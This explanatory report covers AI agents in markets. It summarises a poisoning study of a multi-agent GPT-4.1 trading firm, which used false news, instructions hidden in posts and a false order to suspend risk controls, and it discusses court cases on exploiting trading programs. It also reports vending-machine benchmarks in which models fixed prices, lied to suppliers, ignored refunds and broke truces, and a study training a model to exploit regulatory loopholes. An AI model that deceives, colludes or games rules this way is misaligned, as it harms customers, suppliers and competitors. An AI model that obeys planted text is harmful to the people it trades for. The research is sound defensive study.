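Language-model trading systems often divide the work among several agents, so one might expect the agents to catch one another's mistakes. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, using a simulated trading firm that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Analysts read prices, news and social media. Two researchers then argued for and against buying, a trader proposed a trade, and a risk manager decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The system traded Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and bitcoin on 61 days in the first quarter of 2026.

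Each attack aimed at a particular decision. The success rate counts only days on which the team would otherwise have decided something else.

| Type of attack | Agent attacked | Success when aiming for "sell" | Success when aiming for "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news articles | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Instructions hidden in social media posts | Social media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
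| Replacement with a one-sided debater | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Reversed objective | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| False order to suspend risk controls | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Anyone who can publish online could plant false news or doctored posts. The other attacks require access to an agent's prompt, which a competitor would not normally have. Na and colleagues therefore warn against treating the figures as a ranking of how vulnerable each role is. Compromising the risk manager was so damaging because no other agent checked its decisions. The attack on the trader may have failed more often because an intact risk manager reviewed the trader's proposals, although the experiment did not isolate that effect.

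When the share of false articles rose from one in ten to eight in ten, the share of eligible days on which the attack produced a "buy" rose only from 19.1% to 30.6%.

### Why voting helped only up to a point

In a second experiment, three analysts covered market data, social media and news. Na and colleagues compared several ways of combining the analysts' views, including a majority vote and a single agent that read all three reports and decided. The table gives the success rates with GPT-4.1 models when one analyst was attacked.

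| Analyst attacked | "Sell", majority vote | "Sell", single decider | "Buy", majority vote | "Buy", single decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.7% | 5.6% | 44.2% | 23.6% |
| Social media | 1.6% | 21.0% | 51.2% | 33.2% |
| Market data | 0.3% | 55.7% | 9.5% | 61.6% |

Voting blocked almost all attempts to make the team sell, because the two uncompromised analysts rarely favoured selling. But on 44.6% of the days when an attacker could aim for "buy", at least one of them already favoured buying, so the attacker needed only one more vote. When Na and colleagues compromised two analysts, the success rate of attacks using news or social media rose to 68.7%.

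Voting therefore protects a team only if its honest members agree and outnumber the compromised ones. A firm whose analysts read the same websites can easily overestimate this protection, because one false story could mislead several of them. The results were also less consistent with the Qwen3 models, where voting let through between 43% and 69% of attempts to cause a purchase. Still, every team arrangement was harder to push into buying than an agent working alone, though only slightly for the single-decider arrangement with Qwen3.

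### Changed decisions and lost money

The attack on the risk manager changed about 97% of decisions, but a typical success cost the simulated $100,000 portfolio nothing. This was mostly because the portfolio was always either fully invested in one asset or entirely in cash. If it already held Apple shares, for example, changing "hold" to "buy" had no effect. The portfolio lost an average of $43 per attempt.

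A security test that counts only changed decisions would be a poor guide to how much an attack costs investors, and could even be misleading about whether they lose money at all. Reversing the trader's objective changed only about 16% of decisions, and the typical successful attack lost $85. But because of a few large gains, the portfolio gained an average of $40 per attempt.

Sustained attacks did more harm. Without interference, the voting team beat a buy-and-hold strategy by about 12 percentage points over the quarter. False news or doctored posts meant to make the team buy wiped out that advantage. The team had started with cash and voted to hold in 293 of 305 cases, so it had probably done well mainly by staying out of falling markets. If so, the attacks worked by getting it to invest. The single decider's advantage without interference was smaller, about 5 points, and the attacks reduced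 it by 1 to 4 points.

These figures leave out trading costs and delays, and they measure the victim's losses, not an attacker's profit. A competitor would gain only by trading against the orders it had caused, and one $100,000 portfolio would not move the price of Apple shares. The danger would be greater if thousands of investors used agents that read the same sources, or if the target were a thinly traded share, but Na and colleagues tested neither case.

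Theft is a more direct way to profit, and it is easy to classify under the law. Na and colleagues cite a March 2025 incident in which someone used fraudulent prompts to make an AI crypto agent transfer 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000.

Na and colleagues suggest checking the origin and reputation of sources and regularly auditing prompts, outputs and logs. Their results also support separating the agent that enforces risk limits from the one that makes the final decision, so that a single false order cannot override both. None of these measures would help against a rival like Ada, because her bread is real and the sales figures that mislead Ben's agent are accurate.

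## Court cases on tricking a rival's trading or pricing program

Nobody lost real money to the planted text in these experiments, but people have made real money from the predictable responses of someone else's program. Some of them have ended up in court, including two day traders in Norway, an American trader on a crypto lending platform, and two brothers on the Ethereum network. The FTC accuses Amazon of doing something similar with its own prices. The programs in these cases were simpler than a language model, but they also raise the question of whether someone who deliberately sets off a program's mistake has wronged its owner.

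### Norwegian day traders and a predictable program

Timber Hill, part of the American broker Interactive Brokers, used a program to trade shares in Norwegian companies. Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby worked out how the program would react to certain trades. This let them influence the price of shares that few people traded, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

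Suppose, for example, that a program raises its price by 1 krone after every purchase, whether someone buys ten shares or a thousand. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 kroner, then ten more at each price from 101 to 104. The program's price is now 105, and the trader sells all 1,040 shares back to it for a profit of 5,100 kroner. Every trade is real, and the program loses because it ignores the size of each order.

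In 2010 a court convicted both men of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences and fines roughly equal to what they had made, as Finextra's *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices* reports. Veiby's lawyer accepted that his client had predicted the program's responses but argued that prediction is not manipulation. Two expert witnesses testified that such trading was common market practice. The men won on appeal. Prosecutors then appealed to the Supreme Court, which cleared both men in a final ruling in 2012, as Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports.

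Norway is outside the EU, but its market-abuse rules followed the EU's. The case is therefore a reason not to assume that the European test, which depends more on effect than on intent, covers every trade meant to move a price. It is also much easier for a broker to fix a predictable program than for a court to decide which real trades count as manipulation.

### The loan from Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a crypto platform whose software approved loans automatically. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. This raised the value of his MNGO perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no expiry date. He then used them as collateral to borrow about $110 million in crypto from the platform's other users. Prosecutors say he never intended to repay it.

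Eisenberg's lawyers argued that he broke no law because the platform allowed the trades, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. But in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (the US crime of using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception).

Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the Justice Department could bring them again. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. The platform had measured the value of the collateral itself. It also had no terms of service, and the judge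 saw no evidence that clicking "borrow" obliged anyone to repay.

The reasoning about collateral is open to doubt. Suppose a man pays friends to bid up a painting he owns, then offers it to a bank as security at the auction price. The bank can look up that price, but he has still misled it about how the price was set. The manipulation charge fit this part of Eisenberg's conduct best. The judge overturned that conviction because of where the trial took place, so his decision doesn't establish that the trades were lawful.

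The government appealed. In a December 2025 brief, prosecutors argued that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They also pointed to Mango's user guide, which required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

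The wire fraud charge reflects a wider difficulty in prosecuting manipulation that consists only of trades. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how prosecutors in such cases often look for another charge, for example by arguing that the trades implied a false statement. Judges then have to decide what a trade implies, and a program's owner may have assumed much more than the trader communicated.

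### Bait for Ethereum trading bots

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of crypto transactions. Transactions wait in a public queue until a computer called a validator adds a block of them to the record. Some traders run bots that search the queue for large purchases. If you are about to buy $50,000 of a token, a bot buys some first, which raises the price you pay. Your purchase pushes the price up further, and the bot immediately sells at a profit for its owner. Traders call this a sandwich trade.

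Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT, set a trap for these bots in April 2023. They had acquired 16 validator accounts for about $880,000, according to ForkLog. BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* describe what happened next:

1. The brothers placed eight bait orders to buy tokens, timed for when their own validator was due to propose the next block.
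2. The bots placed purchases just ahead of the bait orders and sales just behind them.
3. A relay, an intermediary that keeps a block's contents secret until the validator signs a commitment to publish it, offered the brothers' validator a block containing these trades. The validator signed with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents.
4. The brothers built a different block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

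The operation took about 12 seconds. The bots' owners lost about $25 million and were left with nearly worthless tokens. The network fined the brothers' validator about 1 ether, then worth less than $2,000.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and with conspiracies to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. The defence argued that the brothers' software had simply "outsmarted" the victims' bots. A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025. FindLaw reports that two of the three alleged victims had neither come forward nor been identified.

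Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, she found that the government had not proved a material misrepresentation. The bait orders did not promise the bots' owners a place in any particular block, and the network carried them out less than a minute later. Traders who post orders in the public queue also do not agree to be victims of sandwich trades. The false signature was not material because the relay never checked the fields, so the falsehood did not affect what it did. The government also had not shown that a signature was a promise to publish a valid block, since it might equally have been a commitment to publish one or pay the penalty.

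The finding about the signature is the hardest part of the decision to accept. It follows from the usual requirement that a lie must matter to its recipient, but it gives the least protection to the owners of carelessly written programs. Treating the penalty as an alternative to honesty is also lenient when the penalty is less than $2,000 and the gain is $25 million, because an agent seeking only profit would always choose to pay.

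The acquittal is almost certainly final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury fails to agree. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had convicted him, and a higher court could restore that verdict without a new trial. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that Clarke ruled only on the charges before her and did not decide whether the scheme was moral or violated other criminal laws.

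### Amazon's Project Nessie

The FTC's 2023 lawsuit against Amazon includes a claim about a pricing algorithm known internally as Project Nessie. According to the FTC, the algorithm identified products where Amazon predicted other online shops would match its price increases. Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a kettle for $30, and the rival's program copies Amazon's price. If Amazon raises its price to $33, the rival's program does too, so shoppers can't save money by switching to the rival.

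The FTC alleges that Nessie took more than $1 billion from American households and that Amazon's use of it was an unfair method of competition. Amazon replied that the agency had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had not identified any harm to consumers, according to Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*. In 2024 the judge declined to dismiss the case. The claim remains unproven, and the latest known trial date is 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

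Amazon did not deceive the rival's program, because anyone could buy the kettle at $33. The rival probably gained too, and shoppers bore the losses. The FTC must show that the price increases were unfair even though they were real and involved no agreement. Its best evidence may be that Amazon chose products by predicting how rivals would respond, which suggests a purpose beyond charging more. Customers have less legal support. Law360 reports that a federal judge rejected a related lawsuit, finding nothing "unconscionable" in a project that matched rivals' price increases and nothing deceptive in concealing it.

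### Whether a program can be deceived

Many crypto traders hold that "code is law", meaning that users of a platform may do anything its software permits. This is reasonable when a platform publishes its code and sets no other terms, since its owners choose the rules and can change them. A court that adds unwritten rules afterwards may punish users for breaking terms they never agreed to.

The crypto policy group Coin Center opposed one such unwritten rule in the Ethereum case. Its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* objected to prosecuting the brothers for failing to behave as an honest validator would. Protos reports that the group worried this theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators.

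Prosecutors answer that a false signal is fraud whether a person or a program reads it. In Eisenberg's appeal, they argued that Mango's algorithm was not meaningfully different from the software banks use to approve loans, and that people controlled the algorithm and could pause it. If a bank's program approves a loan based on a forged payslip, the bank has lost money because of a lie, even though no employee read the payslip.

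The prosecutors are right about lies, and some legislatures have settled the point expressly. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a device that responds without human involvement. Germany created a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986 because its ordinary fraud offence requires that a human be misled. American courts have reached a similar result for spoofing. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a trader whose large, short-lived orders misled high-speed traders, who rely on programs to read the market.

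The judges in Eisenberg and Peraire-Bueno both looked for a false statement that mattered and did not find one. Neither held that a program cannot be deceived. In Peraire-Bueno, Clarke also explained why spoofing is different. The rules of a regulated exchange forbid orders that a trader intends to cancel, so placing an order there implies a willingness to trade. Ethereum had no terms of use binding the brothers that could have given their bait orders a similar meaning.

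A program's owner can therefore be the victim of fraud if someone feeds the program a falsehood that it relies on, but the owner generally bears the risk if the program reacts badly to something true. This division seems fair for simple mistakes that owners can find and fix. It is harsher on owners of language models, who may not know that an ordinary sentence about weak demand can make a pricing agent sell below cost.

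### A true report that ruins a rival

Suppose Ada, the baker who steered Ben's agent with large batches of bread, finds a cheaper way to steer it. Ben's agent now uses a language model and reads the town's trade newsletter every morning. Ada tests the same model at home and discovers that gloomy news makes it cut prices sharply. She writes in the newsletter that bread sales in the town fell by 3% in June. This is true, but sales fall every June and are higher than a year ago. Ben's agent cuts the price of a loaf from $4 to $2, although each loaf costs $2.50 to make. Ada hopes he will go out of business.

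The table gives the likely results for Ada.

| Law | True but slanted report | What would strengthen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Market manipulation | Does not apply to bread | The target trades securities or futures |
| Wire fraud | Probably fails | A false statement that gets money or property out of Ben |
| Computer misuse | Weak in the US, arguable in the UK | Ada enters Ben's systems without permission |
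| Unfair competition | Weak for Ben in the US, arguable in Germany | False advertising about either bakery |
| Interference with business | Probably fails | Ada uses some other unlawful means |
| Predatory pricing | Fails | Ada sells below her own costs |

American market manipulation law covers securities, futures and the kinds of commodities traded on futures markets, but not loaves in a shop. If Ada had targeted a trading agent, her experiments at home would be good evidence of scienter, or guilty intent. The dispute would be over whether a true sentence can mislead the market.

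**Wire fraud.** As in securities law, a true statement can be fraudulent if what it leaves out makes it misleading. Ada's sentence is a doubtful example, since any baker knows that June is slow. Ben's best reply is that the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American common law, treats a fact as material if the speaker knows that the recipient considers it important, even if a reasonable person would not. Ada knows this about Ben's agent. But Ben would still have to show that her sentence was misleading, and wire fraud also requires a scheme to obtain money or property. Ben's losses benefit his customers, who get cheap bread, and Ada gains only if they later buy from her.

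**Computer misuse.** The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who enter computers without permission, but Ben's own agent fetched the newsletter. The Act also forbids intentionally causing unauthorised damage by sending information. Damage includes impairing a program's integrity, but a court would have to count a foolish price as damage even though the agent worked as its developer built it. British law is somewhat more promising for Ben. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer. The High Court held that the owner of an email server consents to ordinary emails but not to emails meant to disrupt it. Ben could argue that he invited his agent to read news but not sentences designed to make it fail. No court is known to have extended the principle that far, and Ada published only one sentence, which other bakers read without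 harm.

**Unfair competition.** In the United States, competitors can sue over false or misleading advertising, but Ada's sentence promotes nothing and does not mention Ben's bread. German law gives Ben a better argument because it forbids deliberately obstructing a competitor. The FTC could also call Ada's conduct an unfair method of competition, and her anticompetitive purpose would help the agency meet the test from the petrol-additives case. But Ben cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the agency has little reason to spend its budget on a dispute between two bakeries.

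**Interference with business.** Many American states let a business sue someone who intentionally disrupts its dealings with customers. In *Della Penna v. Toyota* (1995), however, California's Supreme Court held that the conduct must be wrongful for some reason other than the interference itself. Ben's claim would therefore probably fail along with his other claims. New York makes an exception for someone who acts only to inflict harm, but this would not cover Ada, because she wants Ben's customers.

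**Predatory pricing.** Under *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a company breaks US antitrust law by pricing too low only if its prices are below its own costs and it has a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later. Ada never sells below cost, so her prices don't meet the first condition, but Ben's do.

Consumer law in the US and the EU offers Ben very little, because it protects consumers, not rival businesses. His customers benefit while he sells loaves at $2. If he closes and Ada raises her price to $6, those customers lose, but charging a high price is normally lawful.

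The law already forbids several cruder methods. Ada could not place fake orders on an exchange to mislead a trading agent, invent sales figures to obtain Ben's money, or log in to his data feed and alter it. It is unclear whether the law also forbids true signals chosen because they trigger a known flaw in a rival's program. An agent built only to follow the law would avoid all three cruder methods, but it would probably find no legal reason to leave out the sentence about June.

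A marketplace could close some of this gap through its own rules. Clarke's comparison with spoofing implies that binding terms can change what a signal means, so a marketplace might forbid sellers to publish information in order to make another seller's agent malfunction. Ada's tests at home would be strong evidence against her. The rule would have to depend on purpose, because honest sellers also announce bad news, and bread sales did fall in June.

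## AI models told to run a business for profit

Researchers have put AI models in charge of small businesses and told them to make money. These models have mostly used cruder methods than Ada, who worked to find a probably lawful way to ruin her rival. They have fixed prices with competitors, made up offers from other suppliers and kept money they owed to customers, most of which was illegal long before AI agents existed.

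### The Harvard experiments

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, run a simulated vending machine business for a year. They worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI models on realistic business tasks. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set retail prices and deal with complaints. Some agents ran alone, while others shared a market with three competitors they could email. The researchers asked for maximum profit and didn't tell the agents to break rules or to avoid breaking them.

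Some agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation or by citing nonexistent company policies. Others agreed on prices with competitors. Three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It fell apart when one member found another selling below the agreed prices, which the first member called a "declaration of war".

Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate and thinks the agents' written reasoning can resemble mens rea, the guilty mind that criminal law requires. The working paper is still under peer review. The Harvard Gazette describes the kinds of misconduct but not how often each occurred.

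The simulation charged each agent $2 a day plus a fee for the text it processed, so thinking about a complaint cost money. Agents that at first weighed refund requests carefully later dismissed most of them, often without reviewing them. Soltes compares this to the shortcuts people take under similar constraints.

A shop whose AI agent stops reading complaints still owes refunds. If a customer pays $2 for a soda that the machine never dispenses, the shop has broken its contract. But he is unlikely to sue over $2, so this is a diffuse harm that the law already covers but rarely corrects. The owner could remove the agent's incentive to ignore complaints by not charging it for the time it spends on them.

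### Cartels and broken truces

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran its own version of the test, in which Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran neighbouring vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. When Opus 5 ran a machine alone, it finished the year with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard. There was less to earn with competition, and TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

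TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six competitive games. The model also broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It identified at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between the vending machines.

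According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first cartel, with a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. After the others accepted, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and requested a fine or disqualification.

The 11 broken truces were consistent with the aims of competition law, even if they sound like the worst of this conduct. Cheating on a cartel usually helps customers, though here it saved them only a cent a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol would still have been guilty, because the agreement was complete when the others accepted.

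GPT-5.6 Sol was honest about refunds, which cost it little. Over the six games it refunded $655, or about 1.5% of its final balance in each, and it still won. Opus 5 refunded $8.54. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, the units of text it paid for, with no clear penalty.

Agents have also formed open cartels in auctions. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes games in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models from 2025, traded for eight rounds and could send one another messages. Their instructions were to maximize profit and did not suggest a use for the messages. Sellers used them to agree on minimum prices and take turns winning. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each game out of 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta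 to 75% with Grok 4.

These scores probably overstate the number of cartels, because the judge model also gave 9 out of 10 when a seller had only agreed on a price with a buyer in advance. That may break the rules of a sealed-bid auction, but outside one it is normally an ordinary sale.

### How the conduct changes between models

The behaviour varies widely between releases. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and earned less than earlier Claude models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

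By September, the newest models no longer formed cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. While paying $1.35 for a soda, it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

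GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too, and it kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. But a model could score high without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra, the top model on the solo test, made $15,515 and never lied.

### What the law would make of it

The table sorts the main kinds of conduct by how American law would probably treat a firm whose staff behaved this way.

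| Legal position | Conduct | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly illegal | Agreeing on minimum prices or dividing up products with competitors | Customers |
| Plainly illegal | Refusing or ignoring refunds due to customers | Customers |
| Plainly illegal | Lying about company policy or a defect to avoid a refund | Customers |
| Probably illegal | Giving a competitor wholesale discounts only if it keeps its retail prices up | Customers |
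| Probably illegal | Knowingly keeping goods that a supplier sent twice or forgot to charge for | Suppliers |
| Doubtful | Inventing another supplier's quote | Suppliers |
| Lawful but harmful | Steering competitors towards expensive suppliers | Competitors |
| Lawful but harmful | Selling stock to a desperate competitor at a large mark-up | Competitors |

The invented quotes are the hardest to classify. A buyer may bluff about how much it is willing to pay, and courts long treated much of what people say while bargaining as talk nobody should rely on. But another supplier's price is a fact, and in *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had falsely claimed to have a higher offer from someone else. The supplier that lowered its price to $1.00 could make a similar argument, although few wholesalers would sue over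 the price of soda.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes the two lawful cases, both involving Claude Opus 4.6. The model sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. It also sold competitors KitKats and Snickers at a considerable mark-up when they ran short. Sending them to expensive suppliers might also have been illegal if the model had lied about the suppliers' prices. Neither tactic is new, and a competitor could protect itself from both by comparing prices.

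Most of the misconduct seen so far is of a kind the law already covers, which suggests that the problem is more one of compliance and enforcement than of missing law. For example, cartel law requires an agreement. There is none when agents merely react to one another's prices, but here the agents set out their agreement in emails.

A firm whose AI agent fixed prices probably could not defend itself by arguing that software cannot agree to anything. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two firms' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. The act does not cover price-fixing, but a court would have little reason to let a firm benefit from its agent's contracts while denying responsibility for the agent's price-fixing.

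Criminal charges are less certain because they require intent, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), and the managers may have known nothing. Daniel Gladd, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, discussed the line between civil and criminal liability in a 2026 speech, along with the case of a language model at the hub of a pricing arrangement. Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold the supervising manager responsible, but adds that an agent saves much less labour if somebody has to watch every decision.

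Enforcement would have to adapt as well. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that the Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward in January 2026, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online used-vehicle auctions. Rewards work when a person knows about the cartel, and perhaps nobody at either firm would know about one between two agents. But agents leave a fuller written record than most human conspirators, if their owners keep it. Requiring owners to keep agents' messages would probably help enforcement more than a new definition of price-fixing.

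Firms can also forbid the conduct in the agent's instructions, which is easy and worth doing but may not be enough. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

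### Whether new harms would have shown up

These tests do not show that new harms are rare, because people who read thousands of messages for misconduct find the kinds they already have names for, such as lies, cartels and unpaid refunds. A supermarket could time its discounts to miss each customer's usual shopping day without lying or making an agreement with anyone. If an agent had discovered such a scheme in one of these tests, reviewers might have seen only a good year's profit.

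A vending business also gives an agent little room for invention. The agent can choose products and prices, but it has no loyalty-card records, sales chat or web page to design. Its customers are little more than a formula. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's own paper that every product has a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. No agent can invent a new way to mislead customers who respond only to these numbers. The agents could deceive only suppliers and competitors, who answer emails, and did deceive them.

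Opus 5.5 refused to engage in conduct that is plainly illegal between competitors, but it continued to treat suppliers in ways whose legality is doubtful. Andon Labs does not establish why. If developers train models not to commit widely recognised offences but leave the goal of profit in place, the remaining misconduct will be harder to classify. One model is weak evidence of this, especially since Opus 5.5 also refused to give customers refunds, which is illegal on any reading of the law.

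### What the models knew about the test

The models often recognised that they were not dealing with real people. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model, which was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, worked out that it was in a simulation. Bluffing in poker is not fraud, and a model that treats the exercise as a game might behave better in a real shop. According to Inc. Russia, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, answers that people can generally tell a game from real life, but that nobody has yet shown that current models can. His reply is fair, since a model that mistook a real shop for a test could do real damage.

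Fable 5.2 illustrates the danger. Throughout its simulated year, it suspected that it was being tested. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It also placed such small orders that it missed the wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth. Many of its suspicions were correct, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund requests, but real shops also face both.

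The simulation also lacked most of the restraints on a real business. In the July games, every complaint to management received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and none led to any action. No customer left over an unpaid refund, as far as the reports describe, and no regulator questioned the price of water. The differences between models are also uncertain, because each model had only five or six runs.

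The problem with real machines so far has been that the agents lose money. In December 2025 a Claude agent ran a kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* with a starting balance of $1,000. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, to its customers' benefit. Current models are much better at making money, so that episode gives little reason to expect them to treat customers well. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven machines in real offices by that month. These would be a sensible place to test how current models treat customers, because a customer there who loses $2 can walk over and complain to a person.

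## Models trained for reward that find loopholes in regulations

The agents that ran vending machines mostly broke existing law, so those tests provide little evidence of what a profit-seeking agent would do if it had to obey the written rules. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* by training a language model to get the best possible result under a simulated regulation. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a rule against it and let the model try again. They gave the model no reward for plans that broke the added rules.

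The experiment builds on reward hacking, a familiar problem in reinforcement learning in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may write code that passes them and does nothing else useful. Liu and colleagues argue that regulations resemble such scores because their thresholds and exceptions only partly express what the legislature wanted.

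### The simulated regulations

The 72 simulated regulations fall into three sets:

- **Historical:** 32 are based on real rules with loopholes that someone later closed, on subjects such as insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets. The researchers removed the later fixes and kept them as an answer key.
- **Synthetic:** 20 are invented regulations in realistic settings, with loopholes planted on purpose.
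- **Fictional:** 20 are the synthetic regulations moved to imaginary worlds, with the same loopholes under different names.

The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model could read the regulation, the rules added so far and the scoring system. Its instructions told it to aim for a high score and did not mention loopholes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash stood in for society. It compared each plan with a hidden list of possible actions, worked out the consequences under fixed assumptions and calculated the score.

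### One round of training

In the simulation about airline tickets, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. Suppose the best plan so far scored 250. The model writes six new plans, and each valid plan earns a reward with two parts:

reward = eligibility + rank

Eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best earlier score and 0.5 if it does not. Rank runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring valid plan in the round to 1 for the highest. A plan that breaks an added rule, or that the simulator cannot read, earns nothing. With invented scores, a round might look like this:

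| Plan | Score | Eligibility | Rank | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a trick that an added rule forbids | Not counted | 0 | None | 0 | −0.83 |
| Unreadable | Not counted | 0 | None | 0 | −0.83 |
| Books a direct flight early | 120 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Compares fares from nearby airports | 210 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Exploits a new loophole | 270 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | +0.83 |
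| Combines two new loopholes | 310 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.17 |

Training makes the model more likely to write plans like those that earned above-average rewards and less likely to write plans like those that earned below-average rewards. Gemini then adds a rule against each successful loophole to the rulebook for the next round. The main experiment ran for ten rounds, for a total of 60 plans per regulation.

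Booking early and combining two loopholes both obey the rules, but the loopholes earn four times the reward.

### How many known loopholes the model found

Gemini also checked whether the model's strategies exploited the same weaknesses that the historical fixes had closed. The trained model's strategies matched 61.25% of the fixes, and 90.85% of the strategies matched at least one fix.

Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that leave the model unchanged. Plain sampling generates all 60 plans without any feedback. Repeated prompting gives the model the new rules after each round. Evolutionary search combines and alters the plans that scored best.

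| Method | Historical fixes matched | Strategies matching a historical fix | Synthetic fixes matched | Fictional fixes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training did best on the historical regulations, but it beat plain sampling by only 7.5 points. The model could already find more than half of the loopholes before training, so a firm could find many of them just by asking for high-scoring plans.

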